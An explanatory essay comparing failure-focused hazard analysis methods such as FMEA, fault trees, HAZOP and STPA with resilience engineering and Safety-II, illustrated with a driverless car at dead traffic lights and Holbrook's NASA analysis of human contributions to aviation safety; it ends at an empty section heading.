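# Failure-focused hazard analysis and the resilience it can miss in the design of autonomous systems

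## What are failure-focused hazard analysis and resilience?

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, done early enough that its designers can still change it. Engineers carry it out on aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and, more recently, self-driving cars. Most established methods are failure-focused, meaning that they start from a fault, an error or an accident and work towards preventing it. Researchers in resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s, study how people and organisations keep an operation going when conditions depart from the plan. When a machine takes over a job from people, its designers need to know both what could break and what those people were doing to keep things from going wrong.

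A loss is an outcome nobody wants, such as injury or damage. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. A car standing on a railway line is in a hazardous state, but a loss follows only if a train comes. The distinction is useful because the car's designer cannot control the trains but has considerable influence over where the car stops. According to Leveson (2013), every hazard analysis aims to find the scenarios that lead to hazards, and therefore to losses, so that engineers can eliminate or control them.

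A barrier is a protection designed to stop a known chain of events from leading to a loss, such as the arms at a level crossing. A disturbance is an event or condition that pushes an operation away from its plan, whether or not anything has failed. Fog and a late passenger are both disturbances. Margin is the spare time, distance, fuel or attention that leaves room to act. A driver who keeps fifty metres behind a lorry has more margin than one who keeps five, even though both usually arrive safely.

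### Searching for failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from a system's components. The analyst lists the ways each component can fail and works out what each failure would do to the whole system. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of two parallel amplifiers, either of which can carry the signal alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Nine failures in ten leave the amplifier "open", which does no harm because the other still carries the signal. One in twenty is a short circuit, which always brings the system down, and NASA pessimistically counts the remaining one in twenty as equally serious. Each of these two critical modes has a probability of 0.00005 in each amplifier, so the chance that a single failure stops the system is four times that, or 0.0002. An analyst who assumed that every amplifier failure stopped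 the system would get 0.002, ten times too high by this reckoning.

The same columns serve for a driverless car. Suppose that it reads traffic lights with a main camera and switches to a backup when the main picture goes blank. With invented figures, one completed row looks like this:

| Component | Chance of failure per trip | Failure mode | Share of failures | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
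| Main camera | 0.001 | Picture freezes | 5% | Critical: the car acts on an old picture of the lights and does not switch to the backup (0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005) |

A blank picture, which might account for 90% of the camera's failures, would get its own row and be rated "non-critical" because the backup takes over. An engineer who saw the two rows together would probably change nothing about how the system handles a blank picture and add a check that each image is fresh.

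Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. The analyst picks one undesired outcome, the top event, and steps backwards through its causes, joining them with logic gates. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while a single input is enough for an OR gate. Here is a small tree for the same car:

```
Car lacks a true picture of the lights     OR    about 0.00005
|-- Main camera's picture freezes                0.00005
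|-- Both cameras are blank                 AND   0.00000081
    |-- Main camera goes blank                   0.0009
    |-- Backup camera goes blank                 0.0009
```

The tree has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. One is the frozen picture by itself and the other is the pair of blank cameras. If the cameras fail independently, the analyst multiplies their probabilities to get 0.00000081, and adding the two cut sets then gives about 0.0000508, or 5 trips in 100,000. Nearly all of that comes from the frozen picture. (Adding counts the overlap twice, an error too small to matter when the probabilities are this low.)

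The earlier figure assumes that the two cameras fail independently. Suppose instead that one in ten main-camera blackouts comes from mud that also covers the backup camera. The probability of losing both rises to roughly 0.00009, more than a hundred times the earlier figure, and mud replaces the frozen picture as the main concern. NASA's handbook warns analysts to look for a common cause that defeats a spare wherever a cut set consists of identical parts. It also notes that a fault tree does not list everything that could go wrong. The tree covers one top event, and only the faults that the analyst judges realistic.

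A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method developed in the chemical industry, starts from what the process is meant to do. A team goes through the design section by section and applies a list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", to each important quantity in that section. For example, "no" applied to "flow" gives "no flow in this pipe". The team then works out what could cause that, what would follow, which safeguards exist and whether they are good enough. A flow can stop even when every part of the plant is working, so a HAZOP team may well find problems that an FMEA of the same plant would miss.

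Engineers have sound reasons for focusing on failure. People readily agree that a crash is a failure, even when they disagree about whether an aircraft's range, load and cost make it a success. NASA adds that in practice there are fewer ways to fail than to succeed, and that small probabilities are easier to combine than large ones. In one example from its handbook, analysts of the Minuteman missile drew three fault trees, for an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental motor ignition and a faulty launch. These gave them what the handbook calls a complete overview of a very complicated system.

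### A junction with dead lights

Suppose the driverless car reaches a junction where the traffic lights are out. Nothing in the car has failed. Its cameras clearly show that the lights are off, and its brakes and computer are working. Human drivers usually get through such a junction by slowing down, taking turns and signalling to one another. They wave, flash their headlights or creep forward to see whether anyone objects.

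A large-scale case occurred in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but may request a confirmation check before they go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Fortune's report on the outage (2025) noted that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure. One passenger told The Drive that crowds were crossing because there were no lights, and that he guessed the car did not know what to do, so after several minutes he got out and walked.

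This is Waymo's own account, and it omits how many cars stopped and for how long. The episode also doesn't show that human drivers coped well, since gridlock was city-wide and Waymo reports that police had to direct traffic by hand. Still, it is clear that the confirmation check, a precaution from the early days of the service that had worked in smaller outages, caused delays when many junctions went dark at once.

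The failure table above is of little use here, because the picture is live and the row for a frozen picture does not apply. The top event of the fault tree has not occurred either, since the car has an accurate picture of the lights. NASA describes a "success tree", the logical inverse of the fault tree, in which success means only that the top event does not happen. By that measure, a car with both cameras working succeeds even if it blocks a junction with dead traffic lights for ten minutes.

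A careful analyst would draw the boundary wider and count the traffic lights as a component. The new row would read: junction signals; all lamps dark; the car receives no information about who has right of way; treat the junction as a four-way stop. A HAZOP team would reach the same result by putting "no" next to "signal". The row is useful, and Waymo's engineers evidently had something like it. But the columns have room only for a fault, its effect and perhaps a remedy, so the analyst can fill in every one without describing how traffic gets through the junction once the lights are out. That description would have to cover questions drivers settle several times a minute, such as how to tell that another driver has given way, who moves first when four cars arrive together or people on foot keep coming, and when waiting politely begins to block everyone behind.

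### Resilience and its four abilities

Resilience engineers call what the drivers do resilience. *From protection to resilience* (Hollnagel, 2008) defines a resilient system as one that can adjust how it works before, during or after changes and disturbances, so that it can keep working. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher whose terms much of the field has adopted, divides this ability into four.

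The first is to respond to what is happening now. He argues that a stock of ready-made responses is not enough, because real situations seldom match the expected ones and somebody has to adapt the prepared response to the need and the means at hand. At the dead junction, the prepared response is the four-way-stop rule. People adapt it by letting two cars through at a time because the queue on that side is longer, or by holding back for a pedestrian who has no rule to go by.

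Monitoring means watching for what could become critical in the near term, including changes in one's own performance. A driver who sees that the street lamps and shop windows are dark may slow down a block before the junction comes into view, which gives more margin to respond. Anticipating means looking further ahead, to disruptions that have not begun. A taxi firm does this when it plans what it would do if half the city lost power. Learning means deciding which past experiences to draw lessons from and what to change as a result. Drivers who have crossed two junctions with dead traffic lights expect a third, and some take another way home.

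These abilities can be spread across people and vehicles. During the outage, Waymo responded as a company by suspending its service, telling its cars to pull over and bringing them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began to send the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars would cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. That counts as learning by Hollnagel's definition, although the announcement of the update doesn't show how well it works.

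A resilience mechanism is an activity or arrangement by which a system anticipates, notices, absorbs or recovers from disturbances before a loss occurs. It is easily confused with a barrier because both keep people from harm. Hollnagel places barriers among the standard protections, along with designing hazards out and constraining operations so that the first event in a bad sequence never happens. All of these work only if someone has foreseen the trouble. The arms at the level crossing protect against one sequence of events, and a designer can point to the drawing that explains why they are there. The wave between two drivers isn't in any drawing, and it works just as well when the cause is a fallen tree or a burst water main. If one of the drivers were replaced by a computer that does not wave, this mechanism would disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

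The line between the two is not sharp, because a habit that works can become a rule, and the rule can be built into software as a barrier. Whether a protection still works when events depart from what was planned is a better guide than who invented it. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) draw a similar line between resilience to events inside the "design basis", the set of events the designers undertook to handle, and resilience to events beyond it. Events beyond it include surprises and threats that the designers knew about but dismissed as incredible. They think engineers often manage events inside the design basis well and find those beyond it much harder. A single dark junction was clearly inside Waymo's design basis, but thousands of crossings of dark junctions in a day, with every car that was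 unsure requesting help in the same hours, seem to have been outside it, or at least more than the confirmation procedure could handle.

### Safety-I and Safety-II

Hollnagel later turned this difference into a pair of definitions. *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) defines safety under Safety-I as a condition in which as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-II, safety is a condition in which as many things as possible go right, and it depends on the system's ability to succeed under varying conditions. The two definitions seem equivalent at first. In the paper's example, an operation that fails once in 10,000 times succeeds the other 9,999 times, so reducing failures increases successes.

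Safety-I and Safety-II differ in which events they investigate and how they regard the people involved. An organisation that practises Safety-I waits for an accident, or for a risk that somebody judges unacceptable, then traces the causes and removes them or puts barriers in place. Hollnagel and colleagues call this "find and fix". This approach treats people mainly as a liability because it sees them as the most variable part of the system. On the Safety-II view, work succeeds because of that variability. People adjust what they do to suit the conditions, usually with good results, but occasionally several ordinary adjustments combine to produce a bad one. A Safety-II investigator will therefore want to study the 9,999 uneventful cases, because explaining the exception requires knowing how the work is normally done.

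Work-as-imagined is the task as procedures and designers describe it, and work-as-done is the task as people carry it out. In aviation, designers and managers imagine the work that pilots and maintenance technicians do, as Darby (2014) explains in *Right Flight*, in a review of Hollnagel's book on the subject. The gap is obvious to the people who do the work but hard to see from an office, where information arrives late and filtered through several layers of the organisation. For the dead junction, work-as-imagined is the paragraph in the driver's handbook that says to stop and let the first arrival go first. Programming a car from that paragraph captures the handbook's procedure but not how drivers actually handle the junction.

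The gap matters more in some industries than in others, as Hollnagel and his co-authors concede. They address their paper to health care, where they think constant adjustment is unavoidable, and class aviation with mining and manufacturing as well-engineered fields that need little adjustment. Hollnagel's book does apply the same ideas to flying, but the paper's classification weighs against citing Safety-II as proof that airline crews constantly improvise.

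Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II "complementary views of safety". They say that most adverse events are simple, or nearly simple, enough for the familiar methods to handle, so those methods should stay in use. For the growing number that are not, they want additional methods, such as the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which models how the everyday variation of linked functions combines. By their account, the engineer in the frozen-camera example should keep filling in her table and also spend an afternoon at a junction when the power is out. Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard analysis that Thomas teaches, objects to the label Safety-I as a description of what safety engineers do.

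## How does an analysis centred on failure miss what keeps a system safe?

In November 2019, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) on a NASA team used Hollnagel's distinction to question how their agency plans for automation. In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, they argue that planners collect a great deal of data on what pilots and controllers get wrong and very little on what they get right, then use those data to decide how much of the work to automate. They call this neglect a "significant and largely unrecognized risk". The report relies on the idea of Safety-I, which Leveson (2020) disputes in *Safety III*, but a reader can check most of the report's evidence without accepting the label.

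Human error plays a part in up to 80% of accidents, but Holbrook and colleagues dispute the inference that an aircraft with fewer humans in charge should have fewer accidents. Their example of this reasoning is Uber's 2016 plan for city air taxis, which named pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want to reach "full autonomy as quickly as possible". Holbrook and colleagues say this assumes that people make flying less safe overall. Accident data cannot establish that, because they come only from flights on which safety failed. Without an understanding of what people contribute to safety, they say, any estimate of how safe an autonomous replacement would be is "incomplete and inherently suspect".

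A hypothetical flight illustrates the contributions to safety that a failure-focused analysis misses. An airliner is descending towards a busy airport along a published arrival route. The captain sees a storm cloud ahead, asks the controller for a detour and flies two miles left of the route to avoid it. She guesses that the aircraft in front will do the same and reach the runway late, so she slows down early to keep the gap between them, and lands without incident.

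### A sample made of accidents

This flight will not appear in any accident file, and Holbrook and colleagues explain why that matters by retelling a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, the Allies wanted to armour their aircraft, but the weight meant they could do so only in a few places. A team plotted the bullet holes on the aircraft that came back and assumed that the armour should go where the holes clustered. Wald realised that aircraft hit elsewhere had not come back, so the armour should go in those other places.

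Wald's colleagues could examine only the bombers that survived. Accident investigators have the reverse problem, because they mainly examine the aircraft that were lost. However, they can get the missing evidence more easily than Wald, who could not inspect the lost bombers. Millions of flights land safely every year with working flight recorders and crews who can answer questions. The NASA team began to use both sources through interviews and studies of flight data.

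Accident files alone can make a good protection look useless. Suppose that crews mishear an altitude 10,000 times a year, that controllers catch 9,990 of these mistakes when the crew reads the instruction back, and that the other ten all end in accidents. The accident files will contain ten misheard altitudes and ten read-backs that failed to catch them. An engineer who had only those files might well replace voice with text messages, to prevent mishearing, and drop the read-back because it never seems to work. Across all flights, the read-back catches 99.9% of misheard altitudes, and it may catch other mistakes, such as a controller giving the wrong altitude.

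Studying accidents is still worthwhile. In *Safety II White Paper*, written at the research organisation MITRE for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Coville, Guruswamy and colleagues (2024) note that the risk of death in US commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. They attribute this partly to the traditional search for combinations of events that precede accidents. They favour adding Safety-II methods but concede that few practical applications have so far brought an immediate benefit. The older approach therefore has the better record, at least in reducing the kinds of accident it could identify.

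### Forms with boxes for problems

Pilots and controllers also report events that stopped short of an accident. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System was receiving an average of 1,964 new accounts a week at the time of the 2019 report. Its coding scheme has 14 categories for the type of anomaly, 17 for the primary problem and 16 for contributing problems, but only four for the controller's response: issued an advisory or alert, issued a new clearance, provided assistance, and separated traffic.

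Holbrook and colleagues take these numbers as a sign of what the system emphasises. Their appendix weakens the point a little, because it lists 17 result codes for flight crews, the same as the number of codes for the primary problem. But nearly all of the crew codes, such as "took evasive action" and "overcame equipment problem", describe a response to a problem that has already occurred. If the captain in the example did file a report, her detour could go under "requested ATC assistance / clarification" and the controller's part under "issued new clearance". The early slowing has no code of its own. Controllers the team interviewed suggested adding entries such as "anticipated potential problem" to fill this kind of gap.

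Some codes also treat an action as good in itself, although its value depends on the circumstances. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a rejected take-off. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2017) lists a cargo aircraft that ran off the end of a runway in Seoul in June 2016 after its crew rejected the take-off above the speed at which they would normally have been committed to flying. A count of rejected take-offs would not distinguish that crew's decision from one that saved an aircraft.

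Trained observers who sit in on normal work could fill some of the gap. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), an observer rides in the cockpit and codes the threats and errors that the crew meets and how it deals with them. What the crew did well goes into a free-text narrative, which is harder to count and compare. One survey of air traffic controllers, used in Britain and Ireland, does look for good practice directly, including "defensive controlling", but it covers only five areas of their work. Coville and colleagues found a similar gap when they studied runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway at the wrong time. They write that behaviour such as the quick action of an arriving crew in Austin in February 2023, which helped to avert a possible catastrophe, often goes unnoticed because people take it for granted. They want the FAA's voluntary reporting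 systems to capture what went right as well.

### Procedures taken for practice

When nobody records how people do a job, a designer tends to work from the procedure. In the example, that procedure is the published arrival, which sets out the path, heights and speeds an aircraft should follow as it descends. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study led by Stewart of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% fully complied with the published profile. To comply, a flight had to stay within one mile of the centre of the route and pass within 300 feet of the specified height at each waypoint that had a height restriction. With her detour, the captain's flight would not have complied either.

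"Fully" is a strict test, and a flight that missed one height by 400 feet fails it, as does one that skipped half the route. A controller may have told the crew to take a short cut. Holbrook and colleagues say that the reasons remain an open question and that some deviations may have been necessary adjustments, for example to avoid storms. We therefore can't tell from the study how many of these crews made their flights safer. The study does show that the published arrival is a poor description of how aircraft arrive, which is in tension with the view of Hollnagel and his co-authors that aviation needs little adjustment. An engineer who tested an automated aircraft only on arrivals flown exactly as published would be testing it on the kind of flight that makes up about one in eight arrivals.

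US regulations allow for the gap in an emergency that needs immediate action, when the pilot in command may depart from any of the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. No comparable clause covers the captain's early slowing, because her flight was not an emergency.

### Margins that leave no event

If the captain had kept her speed up, the gap might have closed until the controller told her to abandon the approach. That would have been an identifiable event, perhaps with a report. Because she slowed down, there was nothing to write up. A barrier such as a collision alarm often leaves a trace when it works, but when someone maintains a margin in good time, there is no event to record.

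Holbrook and colleagues object that observation surveys built around threats and errors can miss actions that keep a system safe, because people often act before any threat has appeared. The objection applies at least as strongly to an analyst who starts from an undesired event and works backwards. She can find the alarm, because it stands between a known hazard and a known loss, and the minimum legal gap between aircraft, because a rule states it. But she would miss the extra mile that experienced captains leave when they expect a delay ahead, because no rule states it and it isn't tied to a known hazard. A machine built to her specification could hold the legal minimum on every approach, pass every test and land more aircraft per hour, but leave less room to spare when the aircraft in front stops on the runway.

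### Holbrook's table

How large is the part of the record that failure data leave out? Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, combines three published figures in what he calls a thought experiment. Human error played a part in 80% of accidents. Pilots manage a malfunction on 20% of normal flights. Worldwide, jets had 388 accidents in 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016. Taking 80% of the accidents and 20% of the flights without an accident gives this table:

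| Attributed to human intervention? | No accident | Accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 48,799,922 | 310 | 48,800,232 |
| No | 195,199,690 | 78 | 195,199,768 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 | 244,000,000 |

An argument for automation that starts from human error counts only the 310 accidents. Even if an automated system would have prevented all of them, it would also have had to deal with the 48.8 million flights on which a crew handled a malfunction. If more than 310 of those flights, or about one in 157,000, had ended in accidents, the system would have caused more accidents than it prevented. A system that safely handled 99.999% of the malfunctions would still fall short, because the remaining 0.001% would be 488 accidents.

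The number of accidents, taken from Boeing's July 2017 summary, is the most reliable of the three inputs. Boeing gives 245.4 million departures where Holbrook has 244 million, but the difference barely changes the result. Boeing's definition of an accident matters more. Only 62 of the 388 accidents were fatal, and the others include tail strikes on landing and collisions on the ground in which nobody was hurt. If human error had the same 80% share in the fatal accidents, about 50 of them would go in the table, and the break-even point for fatal accidents would be roughly one in a million.

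The 80% figure is rough. Holbrook takes it from the top of a 70% to 80% range in a 2001 source, which covers military as well as civil flying and predates all the accidents he applies it to. According to an FAA research briefing for 2013, pilot error is a primary factor in 66% to 75% of accidents. With 66%, the break-even point becomes about one in 191,000. Human error is also a wider category than pilot error. At Newark in January 2016, for example, an aircraft under tow struck the tail of another waiting to taxi and damaged it. Replacing the pilots would probably not have prevented that.

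The 20% is the figure with the weakest connection to Holbrook's use of it. It comes from PARC/CAST (2013), a working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and pilots that studied automation on the flight deck. In LOSA audits, observers had noted a malfunction as a threat on 20% of normal flights, meaning that the crew had something to deal with, which could be quite minor. The group says that most malfunctions do not lead to accidents or incidents, and it seems safe to assume that most of the 48.8 million would have ended harmlessly whatever the crew did.

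The break-even point is still one in 157,000, but it becomes much easier to reach. How much easier depends on what share of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident if the crew had not handled them well, and no one has measured that share. The table below uses invented values for it and assumes that the automated system never makes a harmless malfunction dangerous.

| Malfunctions that depended on the crew | Number in ten years | Break-even failure rate on those cases |
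|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 488,000 | 1 in 1,574 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48,800 | 1 in 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 1 in 16 |

In the last row, automation could mishandle one serious case in seventeen and still make flying slightly safer. If fewer than one malfunction in 157,000 depended on the crew, automation could mishandle all of those cases and flying would still be safer. Holbrook's table therefore leaves open whether automation would make flying safer. The 310 alone cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on how many malfunctions need the crew's intervention, which accident files do not record. PARC/CAST gives some reason to think the number is not negligible. The group describes the major incidents it reviewed as cases where pilots successfully reduced the risk. Malfunctions were a threat in more than half of these incidents, and in some of them the crew had no checklist to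 follow.

The two cells marked "yes" in the table also measure different things. One counts accidents to which people contributed by mistake, and the other counts flights on which they dealt with broken equipment. The table omits mistakes on flights that landed safely and useful actions on flights without a malfunction, such as the captain's detour. Immanuel Barshi, also of NASA, seems to have a similar objection in *Operations. A Wholistic View* (2023), which reproduces the table and then rejects both percentages. He says that all accidents are due to human limitations (presumably including those of designers and managers), and that pilots intervene in some way on every flight. On his figures, an automated system that prevented all 388 accidents would break even if it caused one new accident in about 629,000 flights. This limit is stricter per flight but has the same problem, since many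 of those interventions must have made no difference to whether the aircraft crashed.

### Why accident counts are slow to show a loss

If automating a task removes a resilience mechanism from a very safe system, such as an airline system, the mistake can take years to show in the accident statistics. Holbrook and colleagues cite an estimate by René Amalberti, a researcher on the safety of such systems, that the effect of a safety measure can take up to six years to show in the accident figures when the rate of fatal accidents is 10<sup>-7</sup> per operation, or one in 10 million.

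A simple calculation gives a feel for this. Take an invented network with 10 million flights a year, which at that rate expects one fatal accident a year. Now let the lost mechanism double the risk, so that the network expects two. If accidents happen independently, there is still about a 40% chance that the next year will bring one or none, and nobody would notice anything. Over six years the expected number is 6 at the old rate and 12 at the new one. Suppose that managers agree to raise the alarm if they see 11 or more, because chance alone would produce that many only about 4% of the time at the old rate. Even with the risk doubled, they would have roughly one chance in three of seeing ten or fewer and concluding that all was well. (A tenfold increase would be obvious within a year or so. The slow cases are the moderate ones.)

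An airline system also goes through thousands of other changes over six years, in aircraft, training, traffic and procedures. Holbrook and colleagues think this makes it practically impossible to trace a change in the accident rate to any one of them.

Fatal accidents involving commercial jets are rare enough for a single classification decision to matter. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 31 worldwide between 2016 and 2025, about three a year. It lists three for 2025 but excludes the crash of Air India Flight 171, because the cause category was still "unknown or undetermined" when the summary appeared. Including it would raise the year's figure by a third. In a study of Norwegian railways, Elvik takes up Amalberti's argument and asks whether a transport system can become so safe that it runs out of the information it needs to improve further.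 Boeing says in the summary that it is putting more resources into examining "safe or expected outcomes", of which there were about 33 million in 2025.

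## Do existing safety-engineering methods already cover these mechanisms?

Accident files contain few successful read-backs, but engineers can account for them in other ways. Several standard methods consider how people catch a mistake or keep a problem from growing. A newer method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), also handles dangerous situations in which nothing has failed. Together, these methods cover much of what people do once trouble has begun, but less of what they do beforehand, such as the captain slowing down because she expected a delay ahead.

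### Credit for a response

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. For the captain's approach, the event might be that her aircraft gets closer to the one in front than the rules allow. One cause would be the aircraft ahead slowing suddenly, and one consequence would be that she finds the runway still occupied. On the lines connecting the causes and consequences to the event, the analyst marks barriers that could interrupt the sequence. A controller who watches the spacing and gives speed instructions goes on the left, and a crew that abandons the approach goes on the right, so the diagram shows how both contribute to safety.

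Layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which comes from the chemical industry, adds numbers to one such line. The analyst estimates how often the chain of events starts and multiplies by the chance that each protection fails. A protection counts only if it can stop this particular chain, works independently of the others and is auditable. Analysts commonly assume that a trained person with a clear signal and enough time fails one time in ten. Suppose the gap starts to close on 1 approach in 1,000, the controller fails to correct it one time in ten, and the crew then fails to abandon the approach one time in ten. The aircraft would then reach the runway too close behind the other on 1 approach in 100,000.

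These rules give no credit for early slowing, because no document requires it and an auditor would have nothing to check. It probably still affects the result. If the figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from flight records, it is the rate at which gaps close when experienced captains are flying, and some of them slow down early. Suppose they prevent nine out of ten closing gaps. An automated aircraft that kept its speed up would then meet a closing gap on 1 approach in 100, and the final figure would be 1 in 10,000, ten times worse, even though every protection in the analysis works as well as before. An analyst who used the old starting rate for the new aircraft would miss this increase.

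Human reliability analysts estimate how often people make mistakes, and they include a recovery term for mistakes that somebody corrects in time. In the invented example of the misheard altitudes, controllers missed ten mistakes in 10,000, so the chance that recovery fails is 0.001. THERP (the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), developed for nuclear power, also corrects for two people going wrong for the same reason. If N is the second person's chance of failing when working independently, "moderate dependence" raises it to (1 + 6N)/7. When N is 0.001, this gives about 0.144, so the controllers would miss about 1,440 mistakes instead of ten. Such dependence might arise if crew and controller both expected the usual altitude and therefore both heard it.

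An engineer who had done this calculation would see that the read-back is useful and know what could weaken it. The charge that hazard analysis ignores what people contribute is therefore unfair in the case of read-backs. But a recovery term applies only after a mistake, and nobody had made one on the captain's flight. Some of the newer work on cars also starts from human error. *UniSTPA* (2025), a paper on self-driving systems, describes a method by Liao and colleagues that combines STPA with human reliability analysis to find the factors that cause human error when a driver takes over from a self-driving car.

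### STPA step by step

A rental company once fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On car ferries in Washington State, the motion of the ferry triggered the device. Drivers could not leave until enough tow trucks arrived, which brought the ferries to a standstill, even though the device and the ferries had worked as intended. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use this case and several more serious ones in *STPA Handbook* to argue that searching for broken parts is no longer enough.

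STPA has four steps. In the first, the analyst and the system's stakeholders list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to those losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system and not the failure of a part. "Brake failure" is therefore a cause, not a hazard. "Aircraft in flight" is not a hazard either, because a hazard must be a state that the designers never want. The analyst then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards".

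No published STPA of a junction with dead traffic lights informs the example that follows, which is a simplified illustration. The losses for the driverless car could be injury (L-1), damage (L-2) and people being unable to get where they are going (L-3). Two hazards are enough here:

- H-1: The car comes too close to other road users or objects [L-1, L-2].
- H-2: The car blocks the junction [L-1, L-3].

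Including the second hazard already improves on the fault tree for the cameras, which left out blocked junctions. A blocked junction can lead to injury as well as delay because an ambulance may be stuck in the queue.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands go down the page and feedback comes up. Each controller has a process model, its current picture of the thing it controls, and a set of rules for choosing an action based on that picture.

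```
Remote support staff
   |  "go ahead", "wait"          ^  request for help, pictures
   v                              |
Driving software
   |  enter, creep, wait, stop    ^  cameras, speed, position
   v                              |
Car at the junction  <--------->  other drivers, people on foot
                                  (movement, waves, headlights)
```

In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists four ways in which this can happen. For the command "enter the junction", they give:

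| How the command is unsafe | Example at the dead lights | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The software does not give it | The car stays put when the way is clear and the other drivers have stopped for it | H-2 |
| The software gives it | The car enters while someone is crossing on foot | H-1 |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The car enters after the driver who gave way has tired of waiting and moved off | H-1 |
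| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The car starts to cross and halts in the middle | H-1, H-2 |

The remote staff's command "go ahead" has its own table, and the "too late" row describes the backlog in San Francisco. That row is easy to fill in with hindsight, but the method requires the analyst to consider lateness for every command, so the problem is harder to overlook than in a table of component failures.

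The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe command could occur. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) illustrates this with a spacecraft lander. The landing legs vibrated as they unfolded, which made the sensors signal a touchdown. The computer registered a landing and switched off the thrusters in mid-air. The handbook gives the Mars Polar Lander as the real case and says the thrusters were switched off at a height of 40 metres. The false signals were expected behaviour for the sensors, but the software requirements did not mention them.

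At the dead lights, the analyst might write three scenarios for the car that stays put:

1. A driver waves the car through, but the software classifies the wave as an arm movement and still counts that driver as about to go.
2. The software wants to let the other driver go first but has no means of showing it, so both wait.
3. People cross on foot in a steady stream, and the rule "wait until the crossing is clear" keeps the car where it is.

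Each scenario leads to a requirement. The first is that the car must be able to tell when another road user has given way. A designer could meet it by making the car recognise waves, or by making it creep forward and watch whether the other car stays still, as many drivers do. This method improves considerably on the failure table because an analyst who had never thought of waving as a safety measure could still find that the car needs some substitute for it. The diagram has an arrow between the car and the other drivers, and she has to work out what happens when nothing useful passes along it.

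### What the analyst has to know already

Leveson and Thomas allow for links that are neither commands nor feedback, but an analyst who thinks the junction involves only the car and the traffic lights could leave this arrow out. She would then get little from STPA beyond the ordinary four-way-stop rule.

Even with a complete diagram, the analysis is less likely to find some of the other things that drivers do. One driver notices that the shop windows are dark and slows down a block early. If the software does not do this, the car arrives at normal speed, sees the dead lights and stops in time, without coming too close to anyone or blocking the junction. The missing action therefore gets no row in the table. An analyst who already knew about the shop windows could add a row, perhaps for wet roads, where stopping takes longer, but nothing in the four steps would lead her to think of shop windows.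 The same is true of the driver who lets two cars through from the longer queue.

STPA partly covers the captain's early slowing. "The crew slows down too late" counts as an unsafe control action under the handbook's hazard "aircraft violate minimum separation standards", but "too late" here means too late to keep the legal minimum. The constraint protects the extra room that captains leave only if someone knows about that room and writes it in.

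Published analyses of automated cars show how early an analysis can leave out the human driver's contribution. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) studies a fully automated vehicle and assumes, correctly for such a car, that the driver will never take control. The analysis found 27 unsafe control actions, and one resulting constraint is that the automation must always supply a valid trajectory while driving on a highway. But an analyst who starts from the new vehicle need not draw the driver it replaces, so she never has to account for what that driver did. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) starts even later, with a fast-moving car and a truck already blocking the road at a T-junction. Its first unsafe control action is failing to swerve or otherwise evade after the car has detected the hazard.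 This suits a study of emergency manoeuvres, but a driver who had slowed down because the view was poor might never have needed one.

Thomas (2020), a set of slides also called *STPA Introduction*, lists the causes that the method can help anticipate, and includes people under "human error/confusion". The list also includes flawed assumptions and missing requirements, which could cover a designer's unnoticed reliance on waving if the analyst noticed it. Thomas (2025), *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure for the fourth step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck there and partly so that reviewers can find gaps. This is sensible because the method's results depend on who carries it out.

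Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison, STPA found all the causal scenarios that fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP found, and many more, at much lower cost. They developed and teach the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for evidence. Even if the claim is right, the comparisons concern ways of reaching a loss and do not test whether STPA would reveal what people ordinarily do to stay well clear of one.

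### Leveson's case against Safety-I

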